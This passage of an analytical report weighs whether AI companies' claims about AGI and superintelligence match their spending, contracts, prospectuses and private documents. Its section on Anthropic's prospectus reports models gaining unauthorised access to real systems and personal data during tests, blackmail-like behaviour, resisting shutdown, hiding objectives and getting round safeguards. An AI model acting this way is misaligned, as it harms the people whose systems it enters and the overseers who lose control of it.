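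They also labelled 12.4% of their observations as AI washing. A company got this label for a quarter if its talk was in the top 30% for its industry and its action over the following year was in the bottom half. If talk and action were unrelated, about 15% of observations would meet both conditions. The actual share is lower, so it is no evidence of widespread deceit, and it fits the finding that companies that talk more usually do more.

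The share-price evidence is stronger. A company with a talk score one standard deviation higher gained about 1.3% relative to the market in the days around its results. Over the next 180 days, talk brought no further gain on average, and among the companies labelled as washing, each extra standard deviation of talk was associated with a return about seven percentage points lower. Investors could not have used the label at the time, because it depends on what the company did in the following year. Between 2017 and 2021, the labelled companies had also been unusually enthusiastic about blockchain and the metaverse, a network of shared virtual worlds, but Wen and Guo found no sign that they had built businesses in either.

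### Specific and general statements

These studies suggest that statements are informative when they give the direction and size of a planned change, not merely when their subject is specific. Li's talk score measured how much companies discussed their own AI projects, which is a fairly specific subject, but investors can't tell from a longer discussion whether the budget will go up or down. Jha and colleagues measured the direction and size of a planned change, then checked the same item in the accounts.

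A listed company has to publish its capex every quarter, so an executive who promises an increase and then cuts spending will face questions within months. Companies don't have to disclose what share of their staff work on AI. Executives may be more careful about plans that investors can soon check, in which case a precise promise about something they don't have to disclose could be as unreliable as a slogan.

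### From ordinary firms to AI labs

Li left out information and technology companies because AI is often what they sell, and Wen and Guo left out software and IT firms for a similar reason. Their results cover companies that might adopt AI, such as manufacturers and retailers, where counting AI jobs makes it easy to see which companies act on their AI talk. Nearly everyone at OpenAI or Anthropic works on AI, so the same count would be uninformative there. Outsiders want to know what kind of AI these labs are building and for whom.

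The statements differ too, because a retailer that mentions AI on an earnings call is usually describing its own project, whereas "superintelligence is coming" is a forecast about technology. Researchers also had few earnings calls from the labs to study, since OpenAI is still private and Anthropic listed its shares only in November 2026.

Some direct evidence suggests that talk was a better guide to action at the largest technology companies. *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (Kalyani and Li, 2026) classified companies as positive about AI if their earnings calls contained many more favourable than unfavourable words in sentences about it. In 2025 these companies added 11 percentage points to the growth of capex across all American listed companies. The very largest, mainly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, accounted for 10 of those 11 points. Smaller companies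 that were just as positive added almost nothing.

Two years earlier, Bass, Dueholm and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Hype or Reality?* that executives were talking far more about AI without a matching rise in spending. At the four companies that mattered most, the talk turned out not to be empty. But Kalyani and Li measured talk and spending in the same period, so their result doesn't show that the talk came first, or that these companies were spending because of superintelligence. On their calls, Alphabet and Amazon explained their capital spending mainly by demand from cloud customers, which fits an AI-services strategy.

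### When regulators punish a claim

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (2024) explains that companies in the United States can mostly choose whether to describe their AI projects. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, has warned them against AI washing, or exaggerating their use of AI, and shareholders have filed a growing number of lawsuits over it.

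In March 2024 the SEC announced its first penalties for false claims about AI, against two small investment advisers. It found that Delphia had falsely told clients that its AI used their data to choose investments, and that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of a larger fraud. Saniger had raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the authorities, workers overseas completed them by hand, and almost none were automated.

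All three cases were about what a company's technology already did, which investigators can establish from records and witnesses. A forecast is much harder to punish. American law shields listed companies from many private lawsuits over forecasts if they include meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. A chief executive therefore runs little legal risk by saying that superintelligence will arrive within a few years, and more by saying that the company already has it. Even then, a fine of a few hundred thousand dollars would be small for a company that raises billions.

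### Dated claims by AI companies

The table covers only some of the claims AI companies have attached dates to, so its hit rate doesn't measure how accurate executives are in general.

| Claim | Made | Due | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: its metaverse division will reduce 2021 profit by about $10 billion | October 2021 | End of 2021 | The division lost $10.2 billion |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta: he hopes the metaverse will reach a billion people | October 2021 | 2031 | Far behind: under 200,000 monthly users in Meta's main virtual world a year later |
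| OpenAI: 20% of the compute secured so far will go to superalignment | July 2023 | 2027 | Not kept: OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024 |
| Elon Musk, xAI: AI will probably be smarter than any one human | April 2024 | About the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic: AI will write 90% of code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Late: more than 80% of new code at Anthropic by May 2026 |
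| OpenAI: an AI research assistant at the level of an intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own definition |
| Musk: AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level | August 2026 | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

OpenAI set up its superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by that date, spread over four years. This was a specific commitment of the company's own resources, but the amount was fixed, so it would equal only 2% of OpenAI's total compute if that total grew tenfold. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips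 and never supplied the full 20%.

OpenAI's promise was specific, but that did not make it reliable. Outsiders could not see how the company divided its chips, and it faced no penalty when the promise lapsed. The previous section's worked example gave the most weight to the share of compute going to research, but a company's own statement of that share is much weaker evidence than a record of it.

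Meta's October 2021 estimate of what the metaverse would cost it that year was almost exact. The estimate gave an amount for a budget item that Meta had to report, which is the kind of statement Jha and colleagues found informative. Zuckerberg also hoped that month that the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade. That deadline is 2031, but the early results were poor. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2022 that Meta had wanted 500,000 monthly users for Horizon Worlds, its main virtual world, by the end of that year, and had fewer than 200,000.

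Meta kept spending anyway. The division, which also makes smart glasses, lost more than $70 billion between 2021 and 2025. Zuckerberg's talk predicted Meta's actions well but consumer demand badly. Meta's spending on superintelligence is likewise good evidence that the company is acting on its claims, but very weak evidence that the claims are true. The metaverse talk is unlikely to have been a way to raise money, since investors disliked the losses and Zuckerberg continued because his voting power allowed him to.

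OpenAI announced its goal of building an automated research intern on a livestream. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), reprinted from Engadget, quotes Sam Altman as saying "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. The Information reported that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki was firmer on the same livestream, saying that OpenAI expected to have both. Altman also called the two goals the "core thrust of our research program", which is a claim about what the company was doing as well as what would happen.

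On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. Part of OpenAI's evidence was that its agents did 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

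The objection is fair, but the definition is a reasonable reading of "intern", and AI systems were doing tasks of this length by late 2026, so the target was a forecast that came true on time. It is weaker evidence of strategy, because a company that mainly sold coding tools would also want an agent that could work for several days. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI published two pieces about recursive self-improvement that day and suggested that the phrase had become the company's "new AGI". If so, OpenAI has replaced one loosely defined goal with another, although "an automated AI researcher by March 2028" has a date.

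Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, news reports said this had happened at Anthropic. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concluded that it probably had not. An evaluation in the LessWrong post *2025 in AI predictions* rejected the prediction on the further ground that the number of lines is the wrong measure. Anthropic's own figure for May 2026, 14 months after the prediction, was more than 80%. The change took at least twice as long as Amodei predicted, but he was roughly right about its direction and scale.

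**Musk.** On any ordinary reading, no AI was smarter than every human at the end of 2025. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, argues that Musk's new forecast is the old one postponed from 2025 to 2027, and that his errors always favour his share price. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, says he twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and received no reply. Neither ignoring the bet nor accepting it would be strong evidence of what Musk believes, because a million dollars is a trivial sum for him.

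Unlike the old forecast, the new one covers everything that can be done on a computer, which is in some ways a harder standard to meet, and Musk made it after a year of unusually fast progress. But he loses nothing by moving a date back without explanation, so the date is weak evidence of xAI's plans.

### Were the company leaders exaggerating?

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Company leaders were the main group to expect too much progress, though by Todd's estimate only slightly too much. His rule of thumb is that something they said would happen in six months would happen in six to eighteen. Most other groups expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most, while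 AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow.

Some of the gaps between forecast and outcome were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. It had solved 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

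Other scorers broadly agree, with some qualifications. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario, AI 2027, which described a path to superintelligence in 2027 that many people thought absurdly fast. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. An error of that size is common in forecasts and isn't what people usually mean by hype.

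Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that outsiders sometimes expected too much. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88% and the result was 81%. Forecasters did underestimate scores on Cybench, a hacking test, partly because many thought labs would hide high scores for fear of regulatory scrutiny. In this case, labs were more willing to publish evidence of dangerous abilities than forecasters expected.

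Todd's scoring has two weaknesses. He scored his own forecasts, and he had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so the result is convenient for him. Company leaders can also predict benchmarks more easily than most things, because labs choose what to train for, and an executive's forecast of a score can be partly a plan to reach it.

A dated forecast is more useful to an outsider when the speaker controls much of the outcome, because if it comes true, that suggests the company worked towards it. Musk's forecasts about all digital work and Zuckerberg's about a billion people in the metaverse are less useful in this way because they depended on far more than one company's effort.

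Dismissing AI executives' forecasts as hype has therefore been a poor way to predict AI. People who took the dates literally were usually wrong, but less wrong than those who ignored them. If Todd's rule held for longer forecasts, OpenAI's automated researcher, announced 29 months before its due date, would arrive between March 2028 and early 2033. Nobody has tested the rule on forecasts that long, and executives have much more room for wishful thinking when they forecast several years ahead.

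But calling a forecast "hype" is also an accusation about the speaker's motive, and a forecast's accuracy doesn't show why someone made it. An executive can repeat a correct forecast purely to raise money, or make one without believing it, as Halden AI's fictional chief executive did.

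## What do companies say in prospectuses, contracts and private documents?

An executive takes a much bigger legal risk by putting a claim in a share prospectus than by making it in an interview. Outsiders can therefore compare the claims a company's lawyers let into its prospectus with those that appear only in essays and podcasts. Contracts are useful because the two sides have to agree on what "AGI" means before money depends on it, and private messages because people write things to colleagues that they would not publish.

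### How legal risk depends on the setting

Investors in the United States can sue over a false statement wherever an executive makes it. If it came in an interview or on an earnings call, they generally have to show that it mattered to investors, that the executive knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money by relying on it.

Courts dismiss many of these suits because they consider the challenged statement puffery, or optimism too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Zuckerberg's 2025 claim that superintelligence is "now in sight" would probably count as puffery because he neither defined superintelligence nor gave a date. Those omissions also make the claim hard to disprove.

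The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects listed companies' forecasts, including precise ones, through a "safe harbour". An investor's suit fails if the company labelled the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings, or if the investor cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. The safe harbour does not cover statements about present facts, and it does not stop the SEC from bringing a case.

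Congress also left initial public offerings (IPOs) out of the safe harbour. If an IPO prospectus contained an important false statement, or was misleading because it left something out, the company is liable to people who bought shares in the offering, even if no one meant to deceive them. Courts may still excuse a forecast that came with specific warnings, under an older doctrine that judges developed.

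| Setting | What investors must prove about the speaker's state of mind | Does the safe harbour cover forecasts? |
|---|---|---|
| Interview or essay, private company | Knowledge or recklessness | No, but few people hold shares |
| Interview, essay or earnings call, listed company | Knowledge or recklessness; for most forecasts, actual knowledge | Yes |
| Annual report, listed company | The same | Yes, except in the financial statements |
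| IPO prospectus | Nothing | No |

In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a registration statement is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it did not hold the opinion, or if it hid facts about the opinion's basis that would have changed how investors understood it. So "we believe" in a prospectus is partly a factual claim about what the company's leaders think. Suppose Halden's chief executive wrote in a prospectus that she believed superintelligence would arrive by 2029, while messaging friends that she expected it in 2045. If it did not arrive by 2029, those messages would be evidence against her.

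Companies preparing to sell shares must also be careful what they say outside the prospectus, because regulators may treat publicity as an improper sales pitch. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent a draft to the SEC. It made the announcement under a rule that allows only a basic notice, and gave no share price or number of shares. In 2004, Google had to reprint a *Playboy* interview with its founders in its prospectus, which made the company answerable for what they had told the magazine.

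These rules also affect what companies leave out. A company can avoid liability for a forecast by not making it, so a prospectus that gives no date for superintelligence is weak evidence that the company's executives have no date in mind.

### Anthropic's warnings

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. Every company going public has to list the main risks of buying its shares. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus. SpaceX's risk section took up 38 of more than 250 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words and the one in Meta's IPO filing has 15,600.

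In the most quoted sentence of its SEC filing, Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic does not specify in that sentence who inside the company raised the concerns, how likely they thought the outcome was, or whether the company agrees with them. Amodei has been far more direct elsewhere, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

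Anthropic was more specific about past events. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also reported that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist shutdown.

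Anthropic wrote that safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". It added that its models had become better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions might decline. It also warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic accident.

A stark risk section also helps protect the company from lawsuits, so it does not necessarily show what the company believes. If a model caused a disaster and the share price collapsed, shareholders would find it hard to argue that Anthropic had concealed the danger. Even a company that thought extinction very unlikely would have reason to mention it once its chief executive had discussed it in public, since leaving it out could look misleading. Lawyers also prefer "have been circumvented" to "may be circumvented" when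 this has already happened, because American courts have let investors sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already come true.

So the general warnings say little about whether Anthropic's leaders fear extinction, while the incidents are good evidence about what its models have done.

### Using AI to build better AI

A passage about software, which Nolan quotes, is more informative about strategy. Anthropic told investors that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and do more and more of the company's research, including safety research, so a misbehaving model could damage the company's own systems or the training of later models. This statement describes the present, and Anthropic would be liable if it were materially false. It is also more cautious than the company's statements elsewhere. In June, days after Anthropic sent its draft to the SEC,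 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic's own published figure for May was more than 80%.

Mowshowitz took "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, to be the core of Anthropic's business plan. The related warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this is partly standard language. Risk sections often say that the business will suffer if some effort fails, and a retailer might write the same about opening new shops. But companies choose which efforts to list as essential. A company that expected to rely on its current products would have little reason to tell investors that its survival depended on recursive self-improvement, unless it thought the idea would attract them.

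In *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, John Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, responded to Reuters' account of a leaked draft of the prospectus. He concluded that investors could justify buying the shares only if they believed Anthropic was about to win a race to a "godlike super intelligence". He also dismissed reports that the company was profitable.

The accounts in the public filing weaken both points. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, on revenue of $11.6 billion, nearly fifteen times as much as a year earlier. Computing costs fell from 160% of revenue in 2025 to 48% in the first half of 2026. About $72 billion of its $80.7 billion net loss for that half came from an accounting rule that counts notes that convert into shares as a bigger liability when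 the company's value rises.

Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $67 billion at an annual rate. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) gives its June valuation as $965 billion, which is about 14 times that rate. Investors have paid similar multiples for software companies growing far more slowly, so they could have invested in Anthropic for its AI services without believing in superintelligence. The prospectus shows a company that already earns its revenue from services and says it needs something much more ambitious to keep doing so. Its compute commitments of hundreds of billions of dollars are harder to explain by current sales.

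### Slowing down, but only together

Six weeks earlier, in September, Amodei had taken a different tone about self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors had sped up progress drastically since the summer, and that the industry must pursue this "very carefully, if at all". He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

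According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus also took the position that Anthropic would accept evaluators on its own but that everything else had to apply to the whole industry. In June, the company had similarly endorsed a slowdown if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. The essays and the prospectus agree on this point, which is some reason to believe that Anthropic means what it says about not slowing down alone.

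A lab can consistently call self-improvement dangerous and make it central to its business if it prefers a slowdown by everyone to a race, but prefers racing to slowing down alone. Using invented numbers, Halden might value a joint slowdown at 5, a race at 3 and slowing down alone at 1. It would then sincerely ask for rules and keep racing until it got them. A lab that wanted no slowdown could say the same thing, confident that the others would never agree. Outsiders could tell the two apart only by watching what each did when agreement was possible or when it would lose little by slowing down.

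Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the further problem that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Industry-wide limits can protect a leader's position, but they would also restrict its best route to staying ahead if that route is self-improving AI.

Anthropic went slightly beyond its prospectus on 30 November, about two weeks after its shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and announced some steps Anthropic would take without waiting for the law. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. According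 to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

The 14-day wait is a small sacrifice, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model and go without only the new one's improvements. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), a sharp critic of the promise, supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a dangerous level of ability, in which case the waits would total only 84 days. The postponed training run is a better signal, because it could shorten Anthropic's lead over OpenAI by weeks, though Anthropic might have had technical reasons for some of the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement,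 so investors evidently did not think the steps would hurt the business much.

### Did the prospectus play the danger down?

Mills called Anthropic's risk factors the wildest in the history of IPOs and an "unusually candid warning". An expert quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* said this was "not an ordinary technology risk". Mowshowitz concluded nearly the opposite, objecting that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats getting AI to do what people intend as a mostly routine problem, and tries to sound like a normal company.

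Anthropic's prospectus is extraordinary compared with other companies' prospectuses, but mild compared with Amodei's essays. In January he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and according to Semafor he described AI seizing power as a plausible outcome. In September he warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

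Mowshowitz's comparison is more useful for judging what Anthropic believes, because it holds the speaker constant and changes the audience. He noticed that the company also understated its willingness to pay for safety. In the November essay, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, to serve its mission. Recruits and regulators would welcome that habit, but investors reading a prospectus would not. Anthropic did disclose on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. Its purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This legally allows its directors to sacrifice profit but does not oblige them to do so in any particular case.

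*Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the warning about humanity was already in the draft that leaked in September, so it was not a late addition to satisfy regulators. But wording that stayed the same for a month shows only that Anthropic's lawyers and executives had settled on it.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's behaviour to a race to superintelligence, meant to win influence over how others build it. Amodei denies that his "race to the top" on safety means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he concedes that the approach works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

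### SpaceX, Meta and Microsoft

SpaceX, the owner of xAI, had the same legal reasons as Anthropic to be careful when it went public in June 2026, but devoted less than half as many pages to risk. It estimated its potential market at $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion in AI, while Anthropic, according to press reports, planned to tell investors that it saw more than $30 trillion in possible revenue. These estimates cover what every conceivable customer might spend and commit the company to nothing, so they are close to puffery even in a prospectus. The AI sales they describe also do not depend on either company reaching AGI by a particular date.

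Annual reports are more cautious. Meta has warned shareholders for several years that its AI initiatives may not succeed, and Microsoft warns that problems in developing or using AI could damage its reputation or bring legal liability. Any company investing heavily in a new technology might give such warnings. Zuckerberg and Suleyman lose nothing by these warnings, which help to qualify the companies' forecasts for the safe harbour. In his essay, Zuckerberg forecasts superintelligence within a few years, while Meta warns that it may fail at AI, so no future event could contradict the two statements taken together.

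### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI had to be more careful with words because their agreement attached commercial consequences to AGI. Under the original arrangement, the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent would decide when AGI had arrived, and Microsoft would then lose its rights to newer technology. By declaring AGI, the board could therefore allow OpenAI to withhold its best technology from its largest backer.

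The $100 billion profit definition that The Information reported in 2024 took most of that power away by tying the decision to an amount Microsoft could measure. It also protected Microsoft against an early declaration, since OpenAI was then losing billions of dollars a year.

In October 2025, the companies changed their contract in ways that left AGI with a much smaller role. The expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft got rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft could now pursue AGI on its own.

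The April 2026 agreement, which removed the remaining link to AGI, also capped OpenAI's total payments to Microsoft. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell through other cloud companies.

Deleting the AGI clause is little evidence of whether the two companies had lost faith in AGI or begun to take it seriously, because the deletion is about as likely under either explanation (a likelihood ratio close to 1). If neither company expected AGI before 2032, the clause would be worth nothing and they might as well delete it. If both thought there was a 30% chance of AGI by 2030, and $300 billion depended on the panel's decision, each would face a 30% chance of a ruinous dispute over a word that nobody has defined well, and both would gain by agreeing on fixed terms.

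A separate price for giving up the clause would be better evidence of how much OpenAI valued its right to declare AGI. A demand for $90 billion, for example, would suggest it valued the right highly. But no such price exists, because the companies settled the clause together with Microsoft's ownership stake, OpenAI's purchases of cloud computing and the freedom to work with others. Microsoft's request for rights to models built after AGI suggests its lawyers didn't think AGI was a fantasy, though lawyers also negotiate over remote possibilities, especially when a few words might cost their client a lot of money.

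### The documents in Musk v. OpenAI

Lawsuits, unlike prospectuses and contracts, produce a record of what people said before they knew outsiders would read it. Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, left its board in 2018, and sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed its charitable mission for profit. Both sides published old emails, and the court unsealed many more documents before the trial.

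Some private documents show OpenAI's founders discussing AGI as a real prospect years before ChatGPT. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In early 2016 the scientist Ilya Sutskever told the others that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed.

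In 2017 OpenAI's founders argued about turning it into a company. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that the structure he wanted could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same message they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and how it related to his political goals. In his private notes from that year, Brockman asked what would get him personally to $1 billion.

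The argument over control is good evidence that the founders believed AGI was possible. OpenAI had almost no revenue in 2017 and no investors to impress, and people seldom fight over control of something they think will never exist. The 2015 email is weaker evidence because Altman was making a pitch even in private, asking a rich man who feared Google's AI to help start a laboratory.

Brockman wrote his notes only for himself, which makes them the most candid of these documents. They show that he cared about money, but they don't rule out other motives. He could have wanted to build AGI, keep it out of Musk's hands and become very rich, and a person with all three motives would have behaved much as he did. The documents also complicate Musk's case, because Musk himself had wanted control of a for-profit OpenAI and had proposed making it part of Tesla.

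In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. OpenAI won on that ground, so the verdict did not settle whether its founders had been sincere.

Lawyers chose these documents to win an argument, and OpenAI complained that Musk's side had quoted Brockman's notes out of context. Almost anyone who writes frankly for years will at some point write about money, so a sentence about it is weak evidence of what drove the writer. Better evidence would be how often Brockman wrote about money compared with safety or research. The documents also leave out conversations that nobody wrote down.

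They are also old, mostly dating from 2015 to 2018, when OpenAI was a small research laboratory funded by donations. They show that several of its founders took AGI seriously when it was unfashionable to do so, but not how Altman divides OpenAI's money and chips now that he has investors and customers to satisfy and a share sale to prepare.

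## What do US capital spending and compute contracts show?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capex in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Most of the increase is for AI data centres and chips. The table gives each company's reported 2025 total and its 2026 forecast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collected the forecasts.

| Company | Spent in 2025 | 2026 forecast in January | In July | In October |
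|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $131bn | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $91bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $118bn | $140bn or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Meta | $72bn | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $412bn | $640bn or more | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

The companies count capital spending slightly differently. Meta includes principal repayments on finance leases, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its 2025 figure is the sum of the four quarters of calendar 2025.

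Lichtenberg reports that Meta raised the bottom of its forecast range at every quarterly report after January. Microsoft was the only company to lower a forecast, by $5 billion in October, because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

By the end of September the four companies had spent more than $515 billion, so their forecasts imply another $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter, compared with $210 billion in the third quarter. Jha and colleagues found this kind of forecast informative, and the companies are on course to spend more in 2026 than they first told investors. But any of the strategies described earlier could have produced these totals.

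### Which promises can a company take back?

Contracts for later years are far larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the software company Oracle have promised to spend more than $3 trillion, according to *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Alphabet accounts for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier, and Meta for over $800 billion. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) adds that the total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items.

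A company can withdraw from some of these promises easily and from others hardly at all.

| Stage | Who can undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement or letter of intent | Either side, usually at no cost | Nvidia's plan to invest $100bn in OpenAI |
| Annual forecast | The company, at its next quarterly report | Microsoft's $175bn for 2026, later $170bn |
| Contract with conditions | Either side, if financing, premises or permits fall through | Part of Anthropic's long-term capacity |
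| Contract with a notice period | Either side, after a minimum term | Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX |
| Take-or-pay contract | The buyer, only if the supplier fails badly | Anthropic's minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| Money spent | Nobody, though the owner can rent out the machines | The $515bn above |

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, took a $30 billion stake in OpenAI instead of investing the $100 billion described in its letter of intent, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Counting the letter as spending would overstate Nvidia's investment by $70 billion.

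Anthropic reported commitments of $895.4 billion in its early November filings, but not all of that total was firm. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that about $213.8 billion depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding the money to build, or on contracts that could still be canceled. Nearly all of the $213.8 billion falls due after September 2027.

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), an investors' tally of signed contracts, lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments as non-cancelable. That total includes its take-or-pay deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which Anthropic can end only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. These non-cancelable commitments are the closest thing in the industry to Quek's installment costs, which come due over time and can't be escaped.

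### What would Anthropic need to earn?

Anthropic's spending commitments now total $900.9 billion, most of it for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, which would not cover the first year's commitments even before staff costs.

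Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the share sale. That would pay the first year's bill twice over, but it is less clear whether Anthropic could cover the later years.

Cape Fear Advisors calculates that compute cost Anthropic 58 cents of each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, when it made a small operating loss. The table shows how much revenue Anthropic would need for its existing obligations to take the same share.

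| Period | Owed | Average per year | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $71bn | $122bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | $117bn | $202bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449bn | $30bn | $52bn |

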